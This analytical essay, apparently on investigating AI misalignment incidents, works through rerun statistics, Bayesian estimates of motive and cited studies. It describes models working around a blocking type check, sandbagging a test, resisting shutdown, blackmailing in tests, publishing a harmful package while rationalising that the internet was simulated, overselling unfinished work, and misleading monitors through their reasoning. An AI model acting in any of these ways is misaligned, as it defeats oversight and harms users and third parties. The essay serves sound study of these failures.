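0.87¹⁰ = 0.25

So ten clean reruns after an edit are very weak evidence that the edit made a difference. To reliably detect a halving of the rate by the usual statistical standards, an investigator needs roughly 320 runs with the edit and 320 without it.

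The company must also be able to recreate the incident. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, this requires at least the full transcript and a copy of the files from that time. If the model used live websites, a second language model may have to imitate their responses. If the run was long, the investigator must also find the turning point. One way is to rerun the model from the middle, see whether the bad action still follows, and keep halving the stretch that remains. For a run of 1,900 actions, this takes about eleven rounds, provided there was only one turning point.

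### The commit that Kimi K2 Thinking couldn't make

Singh and his co-authors practiced on six environments in which models do something worrying for unclear reasons. In one, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a math test after reading documents about what would happen to a model that scored too well. R1 often took the documents as an instruction to underperform, though its behavior looks like self-protection. The mistake is fairly natural for a model trained by reinforcement learning, since an odd document in a training task is usually there because the task requires it.

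The most detailed public account of such a case concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The user asked it to set up an automatic check on a Python library. Before each commit (a saved set of changes), the check would run a type checker, a program that finds errors such as text where a number should be. Kimi then had to add a small marker file and commit it. But the library was already full of type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix every error or violate the user's instructions by working around the check. It worked around the check in 13% of runs.

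Kimi's reasoning often contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work." That suggested the first hypothesis, that Kimi was avoiding effort. If so, it should use fewer workarounds when there are fewer errors to fix. As the researchers reduced the number of errors, the workaround rate fell smoothly.

Kimi might also have misunderstood the task and thought the user wanted the existing errors left alone. If so, it should sometimes advise leaving the errors alone when someone describes the situation and asks what a third party should do. It never did, which is good evidence against an honest misreading.

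The falling workaround rate is slightly less conclusive. Fewer errors mean less work, but they also mean a shorter error list and a better chance of success. A learned habit triggered by long error lists would produce the same decline. To separate the two explanations, testers could keep all the errors and give Kimi a tool that correctly fixes them with one command. A model avoiding effort would use the tool, while a model with the habit would still go around the check. The paper draws on more experiments than these and concludes that Kimi has a real disposition toward actions that take less effort, which seems the most likely explanation.

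Nobody told Kimi to save effort, and it accepted a worse result on the task to do so. By the definition used here, saving effort was therefore a goal of Kimi's own, though a mild one. This is almost the opposite of the Mythos 5 incidents, where the model recklessly did far too much to finish its assigned task.

The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would catch it. A model that was knowingly cheating might choose the narrow review more often after a workaround than after fixing everything. Kimi didn't, so the researchers found no substantial evidence that it was hiding anything. They don't conclude that it believed it was doing what the user wanted. Kimi may have found the choice confusing, suspected a test, or been willing to cut corners but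 unwilling to cover them up.

### Strategic cheating in stronger models

*Model Incrimination* also concludes that reward hacking is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Here, strategic cheating depends on what the cheat is expected to achieve, while unstrategic cheating is closer to a learned habit.

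This means that a learned bad habit becomes a less plausible explanation for incidents as models improve. The finding doesn't identify the model's goal, though, because a model can cheat strategically to please a user who only looks at the score.

Two smaller cases in the forensics post show how an edit can help distinguish kinds of cheating. Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt to make an older model better at math, and it often simply copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the test software made it state after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers attributed the original behavior to poor judgment. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, often cheated at puzzles, and instructions did little to prevent it. It mostly stopped when its opponent was a human. Its cheating therefore depended on the situation, but this edit alone can't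 show whether it was trying not to harm a person or had just stopped seeing the puzzle as something to outwit.

Some behavior can't be explained from any single run. For example, a model that reports success on unfinished work may be deceiving the user or may have failed to notice the problem. The post recommends comparing how often the behavior occurs across many conditions. If false reports become more common when the work is hard and nobody will check it, a lack of ability can't easily explain the whole pattern.

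### Shutdown, blackmail and the difference between a trigger and a cause

Changing one part of a prompt sometimes changes how an incident should be interpreted. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models simple problems to solve and then warned them of a shutdown. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism, which many readers took as a sign of a survival drive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it saw as its main goal. When the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model no longer resisted.

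Palisade's paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models and describes the models as acting to complete the task. Resistance varied greatly between models and depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. Models obeyed this instruction less often in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. Developers usually intend the system prompt to carry more authority, so unclear wording may not fully explain the resistance.

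The second case is blackmail, in which some models that learn during a test that someone plans to delete them threaten to reveal a person's secrets. *Understanding when and why agents scheme* (Hopman, Elstner and colleagues) separates the influences on such behavior into features of the agent, including its prompt, and features of its environment, such as how closely anyone is watching. One line in the prompt told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed that line, the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%.

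The forensics post lists both cases among its benign explanations, but finding a harmless trigger for a behavior doesn't show that the model's reason for it was harmless. If a cashier steals only when the manager leaves the room, keeping the manager there will prevent the thefts, but the manager's absence isn't why the cashier wants the money. The line in the blackmail prompt asked the model to think about its goals and did not suggest threatening anyone. Removing the line shows that it made blackmail much more likely, but not what the model was trying to achieve when it blackmailed someone. It also doesn't explain the remaining 18%.

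A better test of the motive would keep the line but make blackmail useless, for instance by telling the model that the deletion has already happened and that a copy is finishing the job. The forensics post cites more direct evidence about the motive from another team, which found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. This is evidence against survival as the aim, although a motive could operate without appearing in those sentences. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehavior in its original blackmail tests.

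The shutdown edit is more informative because it changed the priority that was in dispute. If Gemini had valued its survival above its instructions, a clearer instruction shouldn't have removed the resistance. The remaining explanations are that Gemini pursued its assigned task recklessly or was confused about which of two instructions took priority. Either could cause trouble elsewhere, since almost any task is easier to finish if nobody switches the model off, and developers can't write a priority rule for every such conflict in advance.

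### What Mythos 5 could recognize and what it wrote

Reading the chain of thought can suggest explanations that an investigator would never have guessed. When researchers planted false, defamatory material about Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.5's search results, the model made up other results. This looked like an attempt to protect the company. A closer reading showed that the model had mistaken the material for a prompt injection, text that an attacker plants to take control of a model, which it had been trained to ignore. The forensics post argues that even a monitor that could answer any yes-or-no question about a model would not be enough, because someone would still have to know which questions to ask.

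The Mythos 5 incident shows how misleading a model's reasoning can be. While trying to publish its harmful package, the model kept writing that the internet was simulated. To test whether it could have recognized that the internet was real, Anthropic showed each result of its commands to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the result came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from a real system. During the incident, the model clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, or in about 1% of its actions.

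Part of this gap has an innocent explanation, because the copies had to answer the question while the original model could ignore it, as it did in 27% of its actions. But in 72% of its actions, the original model described the results as part of the simulation. It had a reason to expect a simulation, since the prompt stated that there was no internet access. A fair-minded reader with that expectation might dismiss the first few signs of real access. After hundreds of signs, the simulation would have to be a near-perfect copy of the internet to explain them all, and someone willing to believe in such a copy could dismiss any evidence of real access.

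The model came closest to changing its mind at action 81, when it noticed PyPI's defenses against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet." At the next action, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay. It then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated, and carried on.

Anthropic also paused copies of the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to upload the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. By action 250 the rate had fallen to about 15%, even though evidence that the internet was real kept growing. This is the most incriminating result because the model's answers acknowledged possible harm most often around the time it committed to the plan.

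The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that the operators wouldn't see. When the model admitted some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it would still go ahead, it called that number a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

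Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. A person who badly wants to finish something can reason in much the same way without deciding to lie.

Follow-up questions can also push a model toward an admission. Claude Opus 4.7 claimed in 75% of answers that it had permission to attack the real company. When the researchers asked who had granted this permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model admitted every time that it had none. It may have known this all along, considered it for the first time when asked, or agreed with an obvious accusation. An admission after a pointed question is therefore weak evidence about what the model believed when it acted.

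A model's reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when the model's reasoning was removed, but about 1% when it could see the reasoning, because it treated the model's claims that nothing was real as true.

### Signs of doubt inside the model

A model's words may not match what it has registered, so Anthropic also looked at the model's internal activity. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely the activity at a given position resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word. When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control text, even though the model had written no such words there.

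A second tool, the natural language autoencoder, translates internal activity into a paragraph of English. The model called its environment simulated in 234 actions, but in 44 of them (19%) the translation indicated that the environment was real. This figure would be easier to interpret if we knew how often the translations indicate "real" when a model actually is in a simulation, because the translations sometimes include things that aren't in the internal activity.

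The same tool found signs of rationalization in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which the model called its actions harmless. Some translations described the model as "building a justification for continuing." But the model was writing an argument for why it could continue, so the tool may only have been describing the text. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive of unspoken doubt, which seems about right.

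Tools that read a model's internal activity may also not help explain its behavior. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They built a system that finds unexpected behavior in a model's responses, proposes causes, and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case by editing the prompt. They then gave another model a transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behavior. Some predictors could also use one of three tools for reading internal activity, but none did better than the predictor that had only the transcript.

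The tools usually picked up both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never reported that the feature caused the behavior. For example, a tool might report that the coding agent is thinking about the monitor and about slow tests, which are both already visible in the transcript. Most of the behaviors in the study were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools may be more useful for something like concealment. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools should be treated as only suggestive. An internal sign that Mythos 5 doubted the simulation could show that it had registered the doubt, but experiments would be needed to show whether the doubt affected its actions.

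### How an edit can mislead

Experiments can also mislead, because an edit may leave part of the supposed cause in place. Hints that the internet was real did not deter Mythos 5, but they still left room for a very detailed simulation. The model gave up its original route only after a plain statement ruled that out. Anyone who had stopped after the hints might have concluded that it made no difference to the model whether the internet was real.

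A model could read the plain statement as a warning from whoever runs the exercise, as well as information. If it worked as a warning, the result shows obedience rather than concern about real harm. Testers could distinguish between these two explanations by delivering the same fact less conspicuously, perhaps in a reply from someone who clearly has nothing to do with the exercise.

An investigator who removes possible causes one at a time can also miss real ones. If the coding agent has two reasons to delete the monitor and either is enough, removing just one changes nothing, so the investigator will wrongly dismiss both. Aditya and Gerson found interacting causes in their funding-pitch experiment, where the model Kimi K2.5 revealed the company's surveillance business in 65% of runs. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect on its own, but it lowered the rate noticeably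 after they removed several other reasons for disclosure. The rate came close to zero, at about 3%, only when they removed several reasons together.

Testing every combination of five possible causes takes 2⁵ = 32 versions of the scenario, or more than 10,000 runs at 320 runs per version. Testing a well-chosen prediction can take fewer. If ethical concern alone drove the disclosures, Kimi K2.5 should have been at least as open with a regulator or a reporter as with people who had money in the company. It disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. So the recipient's financial stake mattered as well, which deleting the ethical content alone could not have shown.

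The scenario itself can create the behavior. In a companion post, Gerson and Aditya warn that test environments can be contrived in many ways. The forensics post recommends avoiding prompts that push the model toward the behavior and making sure it has a legitimate way to act. The line about goals in the blackmail test breaks the first rule, and several of the hacking exercises described earlier break the second.

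### Models that suspect a test

Aditya and Gerson distinguish two ways a model can suspect a test. It may notice only that its surroundings seem artificial, or it may also work out what the testers are measuring and adjust its behavior to get a particular result. The second is a much bigger problem. In the funding-pitch experiment, Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, but it disclosed the surveillance about as often in those runs as in the others. This is reassuring, although it covers only the suspicions the model wrote down.

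Models that recognize a test don't always behave better. The forensics post cites a study of Gemini models that recognized a test for a particular kind of misbehavior and then misbehaved on purpose. Other Gemini models treated a test as a puzzle with an unconventional solution, or as a simulation without consequences in which they should play along. Test results can therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it.

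This makes it hard to interpret Anthropic's simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had written that some part of the situation was fake. In 76% of those runs, Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the systems were real but assumed the people were bots or actors. This belief was false and badly supported in the original incident but true in the simulations, so a model that acts on it there may be reasoning well about its situation. The same action is therefore weaker evidence of recklessness in a simulation.

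Training may have encouraged the belief that the surroundings were fake. Many training tasks use imitation websites, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes cited this to excuse bad behavior in them. In one task, it bought a ticket with a coworker's credit card and reasoned that it was in a sandbox anyway. Such excuses appeared in only about 0.025% of its training episodes and became less common as training went on, so this may not be the main cause. But a model that has nearly always been right to think its surroundings are fake has had little practice at recognizing real ones.

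### When a test finds nothing

Kimi's choice of reviews is an example of a result that is easy to overread. How much a negative result should count depends on how likely the test was to find something. Suppose that if Kimi were knowingly cheating, the review choice would reveal it 40% of the time, and that an innocent model would pass 95% of the time. With these invented numbers, the likelihood ratio for a clean result is:

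0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63

The clean result lowers the odds that Kimi was knowingly cheating by only about a third. If the test would catch a cheat 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11, and the same result would cut the odds to roughly a ninth of what they were.

An investigator can estimate such numbers only by trying the test on models whose motives are known. The forensics post sketches one way to do this. An agent must repay a friend named Jack Thompson, and one version of it has a secret instruction to send the money to "thompsom" instead. A second version has no secret instruction and pays the friend, but the researchers then edit its transcript so that the name reads "thompsom" everywhere. Both versions now appear to have sent money to the same address, the first deliberately and the second because it used the name it had. A good forensic method should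 incriminate the first and clear the second. If it can't tell them apart, its failure to find a motive in a real incident is very weak evidence that there was none.

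## How far each feature should change one's beliefs

Suppose the company's filter blocks the coding agent's command to delete the monitor, and the agent then overwrites the monitor with an empty file. The security team can use Bayes' rule to work out how far this second attempt should change its beliefs. It needs the prior probability of each explanation and how often an agent fitting each explanation would make a second attempt. Nobody has measured either, so the numbers here are illustrative.

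### One incident worked through

The team starts by giving confusion 50%, a habit or quirk 30%, reckless task pursuit 19% and a goal of the agent's own 1%. It multiplies each prior by the chance of replanning under that explanation, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 100%. For reckless pursuit:

0.19 × 0.80 = 0.152

Total for all four: 0.025 + 0.045 + 0.152 + 0.008 = 0.230

0.152 / 0.230 = 66%

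| Explanation | Prior | Chance of replanning | After replanning | Chance of sacrificing the task | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 50% | 5% | 11% | 2% | 5% |
| Habit or quirk | 30% | 15% | 20% | 5% | 23% |
| Reckless task pursuit | 19% | 80% | 66% | 2% | 31% |
| Own goal | 1% | 80% | 3.5% | 50% | 41% |

Replanning makes confusion and habit much less likely, and this is the only reason the probability that the agent has a goal of its own rises to 3.5%. Reckless pursuit is still 19 times as likely as such a goal after the second attempt, as it was before, because both kinds of agent replan equally often.

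Now suppose the user moves the tests to a faster computer, and the agent holds them up for twenty minutes while it disables the monitor there too. It is now acting at the expense of its task. A reckless agent would rarely do this, so the odds change sharply:

19 × 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.76 to 1

The own goal is now the likeliest single explanation at 41%, although it is still more likely to be wrong than right.

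### How fragile the answer is

If the team had started with a 0.1% probability that the agent had a goal of its own, and added the difference to the probability of reckless pursuit, the same two observations would have raised the 0.1% to only 6%. A starting probability of 5% would have risen to 80%. The likelihoods matter just as much. With the original priors, the probability that the agent had its own goal would end up at 18% if reckless agents got absorbed in beating the filter and sacrificed the task in 10% of runs instead of 2%.

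People disagree about the priors by more than this. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith gave a 25% probability that training goal-directed AIs with standard methods, once they are sophisticated enough to scheme, would produce schemers. He was estimating whether a system would be a schemer, but the security team wants to know whether scheming caused this deletion. A schemer also causes incidents by misreading instructions and applying bad habits. If only one in 25 of its incidents came from its scheme, the prior that it was pursuing its own goal in this one would be 0.25 × 0.04 = 1%. Mistakenly using 25% as that prior would give a final probability of 96%.

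Past cases are of some help in estimating how often incidents are malign. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes ten benign cases, but it collected them to show that benign explanations are common, so they aren't a random sample. Even if they were, they would be compatible with a malign rate of up to about 26%, since at that rate ten incidents would all be benign about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). They therefore can't justify a rate as low as 1%.

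So the 41% figure itself isn't very useful. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that most of the benefit of explicit Bayesian reasoning comes from the discipline it requires, and that seems right here. The table shows that the result depends almost entirely on how often a reckless agent sacrifices its task. It helps to choose the numbers before seeing the evidence. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt described quantitatively how he expected to change his mind.

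### Three signs that count as little more than one

The last column of the table is calculated as if the two observations were independent under each explanation. In a single run they often aren't. Suppose an agent plans several steps ahead, replans when blocked, and favors one outcome throughout. If each sign appears in 80% of runs by agents pursuing an outcome and 15% of runs by agents acting from habit, each has a likelihood ratio of 5.3, and multiplying the three ratios as if the signs were independent gives 152.

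But a habit that produces one of these signs may well produce the others. An agent following a learned script for breaking into networks will take many steps, switch to the script's standard fallback and keep heading for the same result. Say that once the first sign has appeared, the second follows in 70% of habit runs and 95% of goal runs, and the third then follows in 80% and 97%:

5.3 × (0.95 / 0.70) × (0.97 / 0.80) = 8.8

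The three signs together are then only slightly stronger evidence than the first one alone.

When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its attack, it noted that sampling more answers about the same actions would barely improve precision, because those answers are highly correlated. Separate runs can also share causes. Anthropic's four incidents consist of seven runs, but the same outside partner built all the exercises, and four of the runs used the same exercise.

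Evidence obtained in different ways is less likely to share a flaw. Reading a model's chain of thought and asking it follow-up questions both depend on the model knowing and honestly reporting why it acted, so both can fail for the same reason. Resampling doesn't depend on the model's own account. If the agent's reasoning mentions the security team and its behavior also changes when testers give the team a second monitor, these results support each other much better than two remarks in the same transcript.

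### Searching 481 million transcripts

Investigators usually study an incident because it is striking. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe.

If one in every 100 million runs from a model with no goal of its own looked like scheming, a search of about 500 million runs would find about five. The existence of such a transcript is therefore only weak evidence that the model is a schemer.

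However, the total number of transcripts can make an incident seem more of a fluke than it was, because in most of the 481 million the model had no chance to attack anyone. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. That scan led it to three incidents comprising six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In simulated exercises with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in most runs. The incidents were therefore rare mostly because the situation was rare, so selection only slightly weakens the evidence that Mythos 5 was reckless.

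Selection within a transcript is easier to overlook. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in the package-upload incident. Suppose a reckless agent does something that seems to serve no part of its task once in every thousand actions, for no particular reason. The chance of at least one such action in the run is:

1 − 0.999¹⁹⁰⁰ = 0.85

An investigator who reads the whole run looking for a suspicious action will probably find one. In the worked example, the 2% for reckless agents would have to rise to 85%. Even if investigators always found such an action when an agent had its own goal, the odds against the agent having one would only fall from 19 to 1 to about 16 to 1. The evidence is much stronger if the team decides in advance what would count as sacrificing the task, or finds that the agent repeats the action in reruns.

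### What changes as models become more capable

Strong models routinely work around obstacles, such as a package that won't install or a website that is down, while weak models rarely do. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that in the company's tests, more capable models schemed more often and planned more proactively and rigorously, though results varied a great deal between tasks. The released version of Claude Opus 4 schemed significantly less than an early version, so capability isn't the only influence on scheming.

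Replanning is weaker evidence when a confused agent might also replan. A capable agent that mistakenly believes the monitor is leftover debugging code may treat the filter's refusal as a technical fault and try another command. Suppose such a model has a 50% chance of replanning if it is confused, 30% if it is acting out of habit, and 95% under each of the other two explanations. Replanning then lowers the probability of confusion only from 50% to 47%, and raises the probability that the model has a goal of its own only to 1.8%.

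An agent's capability can also make an innocent explanation harder to believe. If the agent could easily have read the notice protecting the monitor, and usually reads such notices, the team should assign a lower prior probability to confusion.

A capable agent that stops after a refusal may still have a goal of its own. With the chances in the table, giving up after the filter's first refusal lowers the probability of such a goal from 1% to 0.3%, assuming that an agent with its own goal would try again 80% of the time. If that agent would instead stop in 60% of runs to avoid attention, the probability falls only to 0.8%. According to the forensics post, a competent misaligned model would probably act mainly where it has plausible deniability, and a second attempt straight after a refusal offers very little deniability.

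OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* raises the same problem for training. When a developer trains a model until its bad behavior disappears, the model may have stopped scheming or learned to hide it better.

The absence of scheming in a model's written reasoning is better evidence when the model has no reason to hide anything. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* points out that reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 had a lot of knowledge about AI training and room to think through a takeover plan. Yet their reasoning in ordinary training contained no traces of scheming, even in a version whose developers hadn't trained its reasoning to look harmless. This is real evidence against scheming in those models. The same absence is weaker evidence for newer models that can do more reasoning without writing it down, or whose training has discouraged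 them from writing about scheming.

### The lesson of the signing apes

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute warned about several of these errors a year before the institute's own incident. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird." Her trainers thought she had invented a phrase, but nobody had counted how often she made two signs in a row that meant nothing together.

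The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee could use language. When he recorded and counted the signs made by his chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's sixteen-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange. The evidence could be explained by Nim signing more or less at random until he got the treat.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the AI research. In a famous story from 2023, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model, so the story doesn't show GPT-4 creating its own subgoal to get around an obstacle. GPT-4 may still have come up with the lie itself.

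In a study of chess-playing models, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was hacking. However, the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, though it might instead have been playing badly.

They ask researchers to report how often a behavior occurs, compare it with a control condition, and state what a model without the suspected goal would do. Perfect behavior is the wrong baseline, because any model makes some mistakes. They suggest replacing a menacing story with a harmless one of the same form. If a model wavers between two conflicting instructions about shutting down, researchers could check whether it also wavers when told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better. For the coding agent, a suitable control would be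 a slow program that has nothing to do with security but carries the same notice forbidding its removal. If the agent deletes that program just as often, it probably isn't deleting the monitor to avoid observation.

The comparison with apes fits single anecdotes better than it fits the main incidents of 2026. Nobody coaxed Mythos 5 into publishing its package, and investigators could rerun the model from the same moment many times, which Terrace could never do with Nim. But researchers still need controls, since even Anthropic's experiment on context momentum lacked a comparison with harmless text.

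### What the 2026 critique adds

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide evidence into three levels: what a model does, what effects this has, and what causes the behavior. Claims about a model's intentions need evidence about causes, such as experiments that change a suspected cause and rule out alternatives. They argue that researchers often have evidence only about what the model did, but describe it as if they knew why the model did it.

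In their experiments, the measured share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which AI judge and cutoff they used to score the same answers. They also trained a small Llama model on unpopular but harmless opinions about aesthetics, and a judge still classified 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned. A 6% misalignment rate after training on insecure code may therefore not be specific to insecure code.

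In another test, two tools for detecting deception from a model's internal activity often raised false alarms when the model was sarcastic or acting the part of a liar. Even if a detector catches every deceptive answer, investigators can't tell how suspicious an alarm should make them unless they know how often the detector raises false alarms.

Both critiques also object to words such as "deceive" and "pretend" when a study hasn't shown what they imply. Gupta and colleagues accept these terms but ask researchers to define them in each study by something observable. Replacing "deceive" with a more neutral word would make it harder to assume what caused the behavior, though it wouldn't settle the question.

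### How much proof a response needs

Demanding this much evidence could delay action. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a very high standard of evidence leads regulators to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence." They also point out that the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights led engineers to neglect safety warnings before it exploded in 1986.

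Summerfield and colleagues reject the related argument that the danger is so great that researchers should accept any kind of data as evidence of scheming. They say that letting the stakes influence how one reads the evidence encourages groupthink, and that work that isn't credible harms the whole field.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the team keeps its estimate separate from its decision. A response is worthwhile when:

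probability of an own goal × harm the response would prevent > cost of the response

Higher stakes lower the probability at which acting is worthwhile, but they don't change the estimate of that probability. Suppose an undetected goal of the agent's own would cost the company 100 times as much as a week of extra monitoring, and the monitoring would prevent that harm. Monitoring is worthwhile at any probability above 1%, so the 3.5% estimate after the agent replans is enough. If withdrawing the model costs 20 times as much as monitoring, the probability must be above 20%, which happens only after the agent sacrifices its task.

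Gupta and colleagues similarly accept that behavioral evidence alone can justify monitoring, further investigation and incident reporting, but they object to presenting uncertain evidence as settled. The forensics post also lists options between doing nothing and withdrawing a model, such as accepting a less useful model in exchange for closer monitoring, or giving the safety team more staff and computing power.

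Casper and colleagues write about regulation in general, and their historical cases don't show that every request for better evidence is a delaying tactic. Their argument is stronger when applied to proof of motive. A capable system with its own goal would avoid giving such proof, so a company that waits for it may respond fastest to the systems that are worst at hiding their goals. They also argue that early rules should help people gather evidence. A company that doesn't keep transcripts and copies of its files can't run the control experiments that the critics want.

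Some responses don't require the team to identify the agent's goal. Replanning alone raised the combined probability of reckless pursuit and a goal of the agent's own from 20% to about 70%, and either would justify a barrier the agent can't get around. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, but still called them serious and described them as "valuable warning shots." An agent that steals people's data does them the same harm even if it was only trying to finish an exercise.

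Recklessness can also do damage without a dramatic attack. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes models that oversold unfinished work, played down problems and often cheated on very hard tasks. The post attributes this to a mixture of drives to appear successful, not to coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. It still predicts that such behavior will be catastrophic if developers never fix it, partly because they will rely on AI systems for safety research that people can't easily check.

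These are one researcher's impressions of models that Anthropic has since replaced, and the post gives a 70% chance that the problem will shrink greatly within a year. But there is experimental evidence that cheating can lead to worse behavior. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged it to exploit flaws in the scoring, then put it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the production models tested never did.
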